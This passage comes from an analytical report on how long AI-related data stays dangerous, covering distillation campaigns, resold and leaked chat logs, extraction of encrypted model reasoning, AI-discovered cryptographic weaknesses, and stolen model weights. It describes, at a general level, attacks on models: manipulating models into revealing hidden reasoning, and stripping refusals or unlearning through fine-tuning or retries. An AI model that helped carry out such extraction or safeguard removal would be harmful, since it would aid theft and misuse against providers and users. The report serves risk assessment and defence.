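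That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Osmonbekov (2026), writing in Fortune, describes the interactions as innocuous and notes that US export controls don't cover this kind of copying. A provider that checks each request separately would find little to object to, so it has to look for patterns across accounts.

Anthropic later published a higher figure. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts, according to the website of the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd. This period overlaps with the earlier one, so adding the totals could count some exchanges twice. If those accounts produced the whole peak, they averaged roughly 850 requests each that day, which is much easier to notice.

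Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made a broader accusation on 8 September in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens, or short pieces of text, from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and write that the Chinese government was likely aware of it. Liu Chang, a Chinese embassy spokesperson, rejected the accusations and called them an intentional attack on China's progress in AI, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

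The advisory is detailed but hard to check. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies infer that the government was aware of the distillation and give no direct evidence that the state directed it. The advisory also lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both came out later in 2025, so either the dates or the list must be wrong.

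CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* adds that American developers face lawsuits for allegedly training on copyrighted work without permission. This complicates the moral case against the Chinese companies but doesn't affect whether the campaigns took place. It matters more here that a count of exchanges doesn't measure how much the student models learned from them. For someone assessing a log, it may be enough to know that several well-funded companies apparently thought the outputs were worth this much effort.

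Copying directly from providers has become harder. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by about 90% to 99%. The three agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. The Next Web objects that ordinary customers wrongly flagged as distillers would get worse answers without knowing it. Neither defence affects outputs that distillers have already collected, and both make other people's stored conversations more attractive to them.

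### Conversations bought from third parties

Distillers can also buy conversations that someone else had with the teacher. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a news summary, lists transcripts from third-party resellers among the sources Anthropic identified. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers these purchases harder to stop than direct attacks because the provider sees only a real customer asking real questions.

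Some of the conversations come from resellers who offer model access at a discount. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes proxy servers that take requests from developers in China and pass them to the provider through accounts that only appear legitimate. The proxy's operator can keep everything that passes through it. Tom's Hardware warns that programmers who use an unvetted proxy are sending their employer's source code to a company that has no obligations about how it handles the data.

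Browser extensions are another source of stored AI conversations. The security company Koi found eight extensions, with more than eight million users combined, that secretly collected these conversations and may have sold them (The Decoder, *Security researchers catch "privacy" browser extensions siphoning AI chats*). One was a VPN, a tool people install for privacy. It captured every prompt whether or not the VPN was on, and users could stop it only by uninstalling the extension (Schneier, 2025, *Urban VPN Proxy Surreptitiously Intercepts AI Chats*).

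Chats that data brokers describe as anonymous can still reveal who wrote them. According to Briefly's *Chatbot data harvesting yields sensitive personal info*, a summary of reporting by The Register, one such collection contained a hash in place of each user's identity, a code that software computes from the original and can't directly reverse. But the conversations were still word for word, often with real names, birth dates, medical record numbers and diagnosis codes. Because the same user always gets the same hash, a buyer can also gather all of one person's chats and use a single revealing message to identify who wrote them.

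Sometimes a chatbot service passes its users' conversations to another company. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek routed live customer conversations, some with sensitive information, through Claude and trained on Claude's responses. If so, people who used one company's chatbot also left a record with another. Users can also publish chats by accident. Cox (2026) reported in *Anthropic criticized for privacy-by-design failures due to alleged exposure of user data* that Google's search results included Claude chats that users may not have realised were public.

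An organisation that wants to know who might have copies of its staff's conversations therefore has to check their browsers and any resellers they use, as well as the official provider. Only some of those copies will appear in the provider's records.

### Unreadable data that became readable

Encrypted reasoning is an example of data that a company hands out in unreadable form but that can become useful later. OpenAI gives customers who build on its models optional summaries of the models' reasoning, partly to prevent distillation, and encrypts the full version. Customers can save the encrypted data, but only OpenAI's systems can decrypt it.

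On 26 October 2026, the security company Xint disclosed a flaw that let it move reasoning from one OpenAI model to another and recover it as ordinary text. Mascellino (2026), in *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*, reports that the method worked at every level of reasoning effort Xint tested. In August, *Stolen Thoughts* had described a related weakness that affected Anthropic and Google as well as OpenAI. OpenAI responded with new protections, but they did not close the gap that Xint found.

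*OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) describes a large-scale campaign that had already used a similar weakness. OpenAI first noticed the campaign on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users, an average of four each. The campaign had grown to 15,000 users by the time OpenAI stopped it on 28 July. OpenAI linked a core group of the users to people working on behalf of Moonshot but published no evidence for this.

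OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* states that the July operators manipulated the company's models into reproducing encrypted reasoning in readable form, without breaking its encryption or gaining access to its stored conversations. The secrecy of the data therefore depended on every model and feature that could decrypt it, including ones that OpenAI added later. An estimate of how long the cipher would last could not have predicted this exposure.

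In principle, a customer who had saved encrypted reasoning before the summer could have read it once such a flaw appeared. This is a projection, because Xint worked with reasoning it had generated itself and did not report training a model on the results. Unlike an ordinary stolen archive, the data is readable only through OpenAI's own systems. A repair there therefore protects every saved copy at once, unless somebody steals the key, though anything already converted to plain text stays readable.

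After the July campaign, OpenAI banned accounts, tightened sign-up and network monitoring, and fixed the bug that let users take encrypted data from one conversation and decrypt it in another. The August protections stopped customers from passing one model's reasoning to a different model. OpenAI closed the gap that Xint had found on 23 October and paid the company $6,000, but has not publicly described the fix.

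OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* followed on 20 November. As O'Shei explains, OpenAI's software now checks whether a model is leaking its reasoning through tool calls, and discards saved reasoning if anyone edits an earlier message in the conversation. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. If every attempt had a 0.2% chance of success, a million attempts would still yield about 2,000 traces. The tests also can't cover methods nobody has thought of, which is how the October flaw survived the August repairs.

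O'Shei objects to hiding an agent's reasoning, because it often gives the first sign that the agent is going wrong. Companies that store logs also can't remove personal details from reasoning they can't read, so they should treat encrypted reasoning as at least as sensitive as the rest of the conversation.

### Rating each part of a log

The ratings below are rough judgements for a typical workplace or consumer log. A single log can contain every field, and a holder who can't separate them should treat the whole file according to its most sensitive field.

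| Log field | Sensitivity | How long it stays relevant | Capability that would make it dangerous | Demonstrated or projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed messages | High | Years, or a lifetime for health and family matters | Cheap inference of traits and identities across the whole log | Demonstrated on forum posts and interviews; following one person for years is projected |
| Uploaded files | High | Until the matter ends, or a lifetime for medical records | Combining facts from many users' files | Projected |
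| Passwords and keys | Very high | Until the owner changes them | None needed | Demonstrated |
| Tool calls and results | High for companies | As long as the systems stay in use | Mapping a network from thousands of sessions; training new agents | Mapping is projected; US agencies allege training |
| Message times | Low alone | Years | Matching with another service's records | Possible now for a few people; projected for a whole log |
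| The model's answers | Low singly, high in bulk | Until free models surpass the teacher | Distillation | Demonstrated |
| Encrypted reasoning | Unknown, so treat as high | As long as the conversation matters | A flaw in the provider's systems or a stolen key | Recovery demonstrated; reading old archives is projected |
| Recorded encrypted traffic | Medium | As long as the conversation matters | Better guessing from packet sizes; broken encryption | Guessing topics demonstrated; recovering the full text of every conversation is projected |

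## Working out how long encrypted archives will stay secret

How long an encrypted archive stays secret depends on the kind of encryption. Many archives rely on two kinds at once, and an attacker needs to break only the weaker one.

### What an archive depends on

Symmetric encryption uses the same secret key to scramble and unscramble data. Most encrypted files, disks and backups use AES, a symmetric method that the US standards institute NIST adopted in 2001. AES-128 has 2^128 possible keys. A machine trying a billion billion keys per second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all.

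In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the owner of the matching private key can decrypt it, so two strangers can communicate privately without first sharing a secret. The private key stays safe only as long as nobody can solve the mathematical problem that links it to the public one. That problem is factoring large numbers for RSA and computing discrete logarithms for elliptic-curve methods, which use much shorter keys. Both methods are slow, so software normally uses them only to agree on a symmetric key, then encrypts the data itself with a symmetric cipher such as AES.

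A digital signature uses a key pair to prove who wrote a message and that nobody has altered it, but it doesn't hide the message. Someone who breaks a signature method can forge new messages but can't read old ones.

Recorded web traffic includes the exchange in which the browser and server agreed on a symmetric key. An attacker who can break the public-key method used in that exchange can get the key without attacking AES. Encrypted emails and some backups have the same weakness because they include their AES key, encrypted with the recipient's public key. An encrypted disk depends on AES alone if its key is random and stored elsewhere. If the software derives the key from a password, an attacker can guess the password instead, which is the main danger for the vaults stolen from the password manager LastPass.

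Many older web servers used one RSA key for every connection, so anyone who broke a server's key could decrypt all of its recorded traffic. Newer servers create a fresh key pair for each connection, so an attacker has to break them one at a time. If each break is expensive, attackers will decrypt the most valuable recordings first.

### Mosca's rule

Harvest now, decrypt later pays off only if the data still matters when the break comes. The cryptographer Michele Mosca turned this into a simple test. There is a problem if

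S + M > B

S is how many years the data must stay secret, M is how many years the organisation needs to migrate to a safer encryption method, and B is how many years it will take until somebody can break the old one. Migration time counts because the organisation keeps sending data under the old method until it finishes migrating, and an adversary can record that data.

Suppose data must stay secret for 25 years, moving to a new encryption method takes 4 years, and attackers can break the old method from year 10. The last data sent under the old method must stay secret until year 29, so it is exposed for 19 years. Earlier data is exposed for less time.

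| When the organisation sent the data | When it stops mattering | Years exposed after a break in year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years ago | Year 10 | 0 |
| 5 years ago | Year 20 | 10 |
| Today | Year 25 | 15 |
| Year 4, as migration ends | Year 29 | 19 |

Even an instant migration would leave today's data exposed for 15 years. It would only stop the collection from growing.

B is the hardest of the three numbers to estimate, but the decision may not depend on it much. In this example, the organisation has a problem unless the encryption holds for at least 29 years. B should measure the time until the most capable likely adversary can read the data, which may happen long before the public hears about it.

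Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA maintains adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later, though the agency has given no figures in support. A collector has to choose what to store without being able to read it, and the obvious way to choose is by who is communicating with whom, which encryption usually doesn't hide. Traffic to and from an embassy or a weapons laboratory is therefore much more likely to be archived than someone's online shopping.

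### The quantum route

A large enough quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography with Shor's algorithm. The 2019 estimate for breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key was nearly 18,000 times as many qubits as IBM's Condor processor has, and the lowest recent claim is about 90 times as many. The drop came entirely from better methods. Condor's qubits also make too many errors for this work, so the true gap is wider. Elliptic-curve keys are shorter and may be broken first. In March 2026, Google researchers estimated that fewer than 500,000 qubits could break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key within minutes. They published a proof that their method works but withheld the method.

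AES is much less vulnerable to quantum attacks. The best general one, Grover's algorithm, would reduce a search through 2^128 keys to roughly 2^64 steps, but a quantum computer would have to run most of those steps one after another. Against AES-256, the attack would still need about 2^128 steps. An archive that depends only on AES-256 is therefore at little risk from any quantum attack known today.

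Governments have set deadlines for moving to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 gives US agencies until 2035 to finish, Matishak and Martin report. Their most important systems must switch to post-quantum key agreement by 2030 and signatures by 2031. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA's own rules set a deadline of 1 January 2027 for national security systems. Key agreement comes before signatures because attackers can record encrypted data now and decrypt it once quantum computers can break today's cryptography, but they can't forge signatures until then.

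These dates are targets for finishing the work, so they are more useful for estimating M than for forecasting when the encryption will fail. An agency that finishes at the end of 2030 takes about four years, as in the example. One that finishes at the end of 2035 takes about nine. If the old encryption is broken in year 10, the last secrets the agency protected with it that must be kept for 25 years would be exposed for 24 of them.

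### What Claude found in July 2026

Unlike a quantum computer, which is a visible engineering project, a new mathematical attack can arrive without warning and may run on ordinary computers. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described several such attacks that its model Claude Mythos Preview found.

One attack was on HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering as a post-quantum standard. Experts had reviewed it for two years. Mythos found a hidden symmetry in the mathematical object behind it, which cut the expected number of steps needed to recover a key for HAWK-256, its smallest version, from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Finding the attack took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, under a supervisor who was not an expert in the field. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports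 that the attack recovers a key in 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, but notes that HAWK-256 is a challenge for researchers and is not meant for real use. The larger versions remain impractical to attack. Wetmore's *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (2026) reports that doubling the key size would restore HAWK's strength but remove much of its appeal, and that its designers later withdrew it.

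AES-128 scrambles each block of data in ten rounds, and researchers measure its safety margin by attacking versions with fewer rounds. Mythos improved the best attack of its type on seven rounds. The older attack had to try 256 values for one unknown and look each one up in a vast table. Mythos devised a fingerprint that is the same for every value, so the attacker no longer has to guess the unknown. Together with some other changes, this made the attack 200 to 800 times faster.

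The largest practical advance was on LEA, an international standard for low-power devices. LEA has 24 rounds, and the best published attack on 13 of them needed 2^98 pairs of texts. Mythos's attack needed fewer than 2^30 texts and took under an hour on a desktop computer. Mythos also found a practical attack on 6 of the 32 rounds of Serpent, another symmetric cipher.

Other models can do some of this work too. Anthropic and several universities built CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 tasks in breaking ciphers and related methods. *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the results for five models, one of them open-weight. The models broke between 65% and 86% of the schemes that already had a known practical attack, though some of that success may come from remembering published papers. Each model also broke between 6 and 12 full-strength schemes with no known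 practical attack, which is more worrying for old archives.

### What these attacks would do to an archive

None of the July attacks decrypts stored files. HAWK is a signature scheme that nobody had deployed, so breaking it reveals no encrypted data.

The AES attack works only if the key's owner encrypts about 2^105 texts chosen by the attacker. Someone who has only a stolen archive can't choose any of the texts, and even a petabyte of encrypted data contains only about 2^46 AES blocks. The attack also covers just seven rounds, while real files use all ten. A faster attack on seven rounds is a reason to watch AES, but not to shorten an estimate of how long it will last.

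The LEA attack is closer to something a thief could use. It needs 2^30 texts, or about 17 gigabytes, and a backup of a whole disk might contain that much publicly available software. The attack currently doesn't reach all 24 rounds or work with arbitrary known text. If it did both, a thief could compare the public files with their encrypted copies and recover the key to everything else.

There is a good argument that established symmetric ciphers will survive better AI, because their designers can mix data in deliberately messy ways and add extra rounds for safety. Designers of public-key methods have less freedom, because each method needs a problem that is easy to compute in one direction but hard to reverse without the private key. People have found only a handful of suitable problems, and the neat structure of these problems gives attackers more to exploit.

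Anthropic expects that many of the ciphers protecting modern systems have had too little scrutiny and may contain weaknesses that models will soon find. This doesn't rule out confidence in AES, which cryptographers have studied more than almost any other cipher. But knowing that an archive's cipher is symmetric isn't enough to judge how well the archive is protected.

The time it takes to check results also affects how much warning the public gets. Mythos took a week to find its AES attack, and two researchers then spent nearly a month confirming it. An attacker with a practical method can skip that work, because recovering a key proves the method works.

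### The undisclosed weaknesses

Outsiders can't examine the most important result since July. On 2 December, US agencies warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so they affect old recordings as well as new traffic. The companies said that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected and that there is no immediate threat to the public. They won't publish their methods, and they plan to switch their own systems by mid-2027, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*.

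We can only infer which methods are affected. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts thought. The NSA told operators to look for several methods, including every elliptic curve except two larger ones, but did not list RSA. Valsorda also thinks the attack runs on ordinary computers, because the agencies mentioned no major advance in quantum hardware.

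Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure. The NSA's earlier guidance already specified one of the larger curves and long RSA keys, so the agency would probably have made the same choices without any new attack. This is a fair objection to drawing such strong conclusions from the list, but it doesn't explain what Google did the next day. *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that from 15 March 2027 the browser will stop trusting certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites, if their keys use P-256, the most common 256-bit curve for this purpose. Google is unlikely to risk disrupting websites at three months' notice just to follow old advice.

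RSA may not be safe either. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post by Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare. Prince says Cloudflare received a briefing, and he advises people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. The UK's cyber security agency confirmed that the discovery is new and valid. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency's chief technology officer would not name the algorithms or say whether the attack needs a quantum computer.

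None of this shows that anyone can read recorded traffic today. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, and a weakness can be far from a usable attack. But the US agencies ruled out only an "immediate and widespread" threat. Valsorda points out that this wording would also fit an attack that only a few organisations can afford. The agencies' statement therefore does little to reassure someone whose likely adversary is an intelligence agency.

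For data that relied on 256-bit curves, this means trying a much smaller B, the number of years until the encryption is broken, in Mosca's rule. If the break comes in year 2, a secret sent today that must be kept for 25 years is exposed for the last 23. Anything sent under the old method in years 3 and 4 can be read as soon as it is sent.

Future discoveries may come with even less public detail. The blog post *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI told its researchers to stop using AI on mathematics that might break encryption. Others may continue such work, and the Chinese developer MiniMax has published a report on practical cryptanalysis using an internal model.

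### Whether the replacements will last

ML-KEM, one of NIST's post-quantum standards, is the main replacement for RSA and elliptic curves in key agreement. It relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. ML-KEM uses lattices with extra algebraic structure to keep the keys small. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by unreleased Claude models, that exploits this kind of structure.

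The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time, leaving out smaller factors, as

n^(poly(k) · log n)

Here n is the size of each structured part, k is the number of parts, and poly(k) is some polynomial in k. For large n, this grows far more slowly than cryptographers had expected. But ML-KEM fixes n at 256, where the polynomial and the omitted factors dominate. The new attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break even the smallest version of ML-KEM, and older attacks take less computation. The group of outside cryptographers recommends continuing the move to post-quantum methods.

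It is less clear how reassuring those factors are. In *Now It Can Be Told*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) agrees that there is no imminent danger but warns that the resources such attacks need often fall. Aaronson had long wondered why NIST didn't accept larger keys in exchange for lattices with less structure. The review group also expects the attack to improve, though perhaps not in ways that make ML-KEM itself easier to break. According to *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026), Anthropic now has less long-term confidence in structured lattices and more in unstructured ones, but still ranks ML-KEM among the strongest public-key algorithms available.

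Researchers still dispute another possible threat to lattice-based encryption. In August, Daniel Simon of Amazon claimed to have found a fast quantum algorithm for a related problem, but other researchers published a result that appears to rule it out. *Quantum Security & PQC* (2026) notes that neither paper describes a practical attack on ML-KEM.

A common precaution is a hybrid, which combines ML-KEM with an older method so that an attacker has to break both. The most widely available hybrid uses X25519, which is based on a 256-bit elliptic curve. If Valsorda is right about those curves, X25519 may add little protection against anyone who knows the new attack, leaving a recording's secrecy almost entirely dependent on ML-KEM. The recording would still be far safer than one without ML-KEM, but nobody can promise that it will stay secret for 25 years.

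### The most exposed archives

Recordings of traffic that used only RSA or elliptic curves are the most exposed. They include nearly all web traffic from before 2024, when browsers began to add post-quantum key agreement by default, and any later connection where one side didn't support it. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) lists Chrome, Safari, Signal and iMessage among the software that now uses ML-KEM, but updating an app doesn't protect messages recorded before the update. Old emails and backups are just as exposed if their key is stored with them and encrypted with RSA. Owners of any of this data should assume that a well-funded adversary with a copy may be able to read it within a few years.

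Archives that use little-studied ciphers are harder to judge. They may come from radios, industrial equipment or products whose makers designed their own encryption. There may be no published attack only because nobody has looked for one. Anthropic's two main results cost about $100,000 each, so a government or a large criminal group can now afford to look. A long key is weak evidence that such a cipher is safe unless specialists have examined the full cipher with current models.

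Public ledgers, such as the one behind bitcoin, are unusual because an attacker doesn't have to steal the data, since thousands of computers already hold the complete record. Bitcoin uses a 256-bit elliptic curve for signatures, and breaking it would let an attacker forge payments from any account whose public key appears on the ledger. In *Prince*, Constantin (2026) writes that bitcoin's price fell to a two-year low as the US warning raised doubts about such curves. If the network adopts a safer signature method, owners can move their coins to new keys, but those who have lost their keys cannot. Some other ledgers also use elliptic curves to hide who paid whom. Moving the coins would not keep those past payments secret, because anyone can already have a copy of the record.

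## Assessing the future risk from stolen model weights

A stolen model can be used immediately, unlike an encrypted archive. How dangerous it is later depends on whether better tools and training methods improve it faster than freely available models catch up.

### What a thief gets

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model, which is far cheaper. The research organisation RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

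The thief still needs suitable hardware. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. That is far too much for a home computer's graphics card, but it fits in the memory of one server with eight recent data-centre chips, which cloud companies rent by the hour. With one server, the thief could use the model to plan an attack or search through stolen files. Running thousands of copies at once takes a data centre, so a government could do much more with the same file than a small gang could.

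The thief also needs software that matches the model's architecture, the design that determines how the weights fit together. RAND thinks a thief might work out the architecture from the structure of the file. It is also easy to steal separately, because an engineer can memorize it. Finally, the thief needs some experience running large models. Sella Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, considers all these requirements minor compared with producing the weights (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*).

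A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model. It can't do any of this with a stolen copy. The UK government's AI Security Institute makes the same point about published weights in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

### Why an old file can become more dangerous

In 2023, Davidson, Denain and colleagues reviewed ways to improve a finished model without repeating its training, such as better prompts, tools and fine-tuning. They estimated how much more training computation would have produced the same improvement. For most methods it was more than five times as much, and for some more than twenty times. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The models they studied are long obsolete, but newer results support the same conclusion.

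Fine-tuning can now change a model considerably within months. The Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and GLM-5.3 in August. Both use the same base model, the model produced by the first and longest stage of training. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as attributing every gain to the later stages. According to *Open-weight models*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each. Some of that ability may already have existed in GLM-5.2. Z.ai also had a company's staff and computing power, which most thieves would lack.

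Better tools can make a stolen model more capable without any change to its weights. In Wen and Li's experiment, web search more than tripled the share of interviews for which Kimi K3 could confidently name the interviewee. Agent software may matter even more for long tasks. AISI tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or just lost track of a long plan. Better agent software could fix the planning problem in an old copy of the weights, but not a lack of hacking skill.

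Cheaper hardware helps a thief more slowly. An older Epoch AI estimate is that the computing power per dollar of AI chips grows by about 30% a year. At that rate, a simulated attack that costs $85 to run would cost about $23 after five years. AI prices have fallen much faster, mainly because newer models need less computing, which doesn't help a thief with an old file. AISI put the cost per task at $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for the newer, open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, on tasks that both models solved every time. Those are list prices, and a thief would pay only for the computing.

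A thief can also recover abilities that the developer tried to suppress. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and some use unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge. Both tend to hide an ability without removing it. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that someone with the weights could undo leading unlearning methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning. Each step is one small adjustment of the weights, and training a model from scratch takes many thousands. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals without fine-tuning, simply by trying again.

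Adding an ability that a model never acquired is harder than removing its refusals. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes small models trained on data from which text about dangerous biology had been removed. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the missing subject. They could still use such information when given it, so a search tool might restore part of what was removed. An assessor should therefore find out what a model learned in training and give little weight to how often it refuses.

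Finally, the weights contain some of the training data. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues spent $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages, some with real people's contact details. ChatGPT had seemed to leak very little until the researchers found an unusual kind of request that made it release training text 150 times as often. A thief can also use each new extraction method on weights stolen before the method was discovered.

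Nasr and colleagues had no access to ChatGPT's weights. Someone who has a model's weights can run unlimited queries unobserved and calculate the probability the model assigns to any sentence. They could take a medical record they partly know, fill in ten different diagnoses, and see which version scores highest. This produces false matches, because the model may favour a diagnosis that fits the rest of the record without having memorised it. Models memorise text that appears many times in the training data much more reliably than text that appears once. A developer can measure the danger by planting invented records in the training data and later checking how many an attack recovers.

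### Why a stolen model loses its lead

In March 2023, the weights of Meta's LLaMA, one of the most capable models of its time, leaked online. Meta could not recall them, but the leak matters little now because anyone can download far better models.

Researchers measure how quickly this happens by finding how long ago a closed model, one whose weights are private, first reached the level of the current best open-weight model. The latest estimate comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on an index of general ability, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

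Epoch AI, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) give other estimates. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers haven't seen.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
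| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyberattack skills | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyberattack skills | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Understanding photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |

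General tests show the shortest lags for open-weight models, but they may overstate these models' ability. If a developer tunes a model to well-known public tests, its scores on those tests will rise more than its ability on unfamiliar work. This would explain why the lag looks almost twice as long on private tests.

A model can also lag much further behind on one dangerous skill than on general ability. When Kimi K3's weights came out, Raschka's measure put it 95 days behind the closed models. But *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2% in cyber tests by the UK and US governments, against an average of 76.2% for leading US models. One of the tests in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a complete attack.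 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, had already judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the best open-weight model at cyber tasks, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed US models. An assessor should therefore use the lag for the harm they are worried about, not the general lag.

It isn't clear whether the gap is closing. AISI found a lag in cyber ability of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so by its measure open-weight models have since caught up somewhat. But Epoch AI's average lag in general ability grew from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. AISI also warns that its estimate can't be used to predict how soon open-weight models will match the jump in cyber ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

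The lag also depends on companies continuing to publish their weights. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The developers of Kimi and GLM are among the companies that US agencies accuse of distillation, so better defences against it could slow them down.

A stolen model can become less useful even if no open-weight model overtakes it, because software makers can use newer models to find and repair the flaws it would exploit. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for this work. But repairs take time to reach users, and the Firefox attacks exploited that delay.

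Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing site Hugging Face, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a system which stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, who opposes publishing models with dangerous abilities, replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, which is too fast for a hospital to match. This objection is convincing for organisations that depend on old equipment, but less so for a browser that updates itself.

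Stolen weights also become outdated. A model that finished training in 2026 contains no information about software written in 2028. Search can supply the missing facts, but new skills require more training, which takes money and expertise.

### Comparing the stolen model with a free one

The two sets of forces can be combined in one comparison, which an assessor makes separately for each harmful task and each date:

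added risk = R(stolen model) − R(best open-weight model)

R is how well a particular attacker could carry out the task with that model, using the tools, fine-tuning and computing power available at that date. If the result is zero or less, the theft does not increase the danger from that task, because the attacker would do at least as well with a model that is free to download.

Suppose a stolen model succeeds at 40% of a set of tasks at the time of the theft, when the best open-weight model succeeds at 20%. A year later, better tools have raised the stolen model to 60%, but a new open-weight model reaches 65% with the same tools. The theft no longer adds to the risk, even though the stolen model has become more dangerous, because the thief could do better with the open-weight model. Most changes that improve an old stolen model also improve open-weight models, so they rarely restore its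 lead. RAND similarly argues that securing particular copies of a published model has no value once anyone can download it.

Epoch AI's index of general ability lets us try the comparison on a real model. Suppose a thief had copied GPT-5 on its release day, 7 August 2025, when it scored 150.0 on the index.

| Date | Best open-weight model so far | Its score | GPT-5's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | Qwen3-235B | 145.8 | 4.2 |
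| 1 December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 146.5 | 3.5 |
| 27 January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 | 1.8 |
| 7 April 2026 | GLM-5.1 | 149.9 | 0.1 |
| 20 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | −1.6 |

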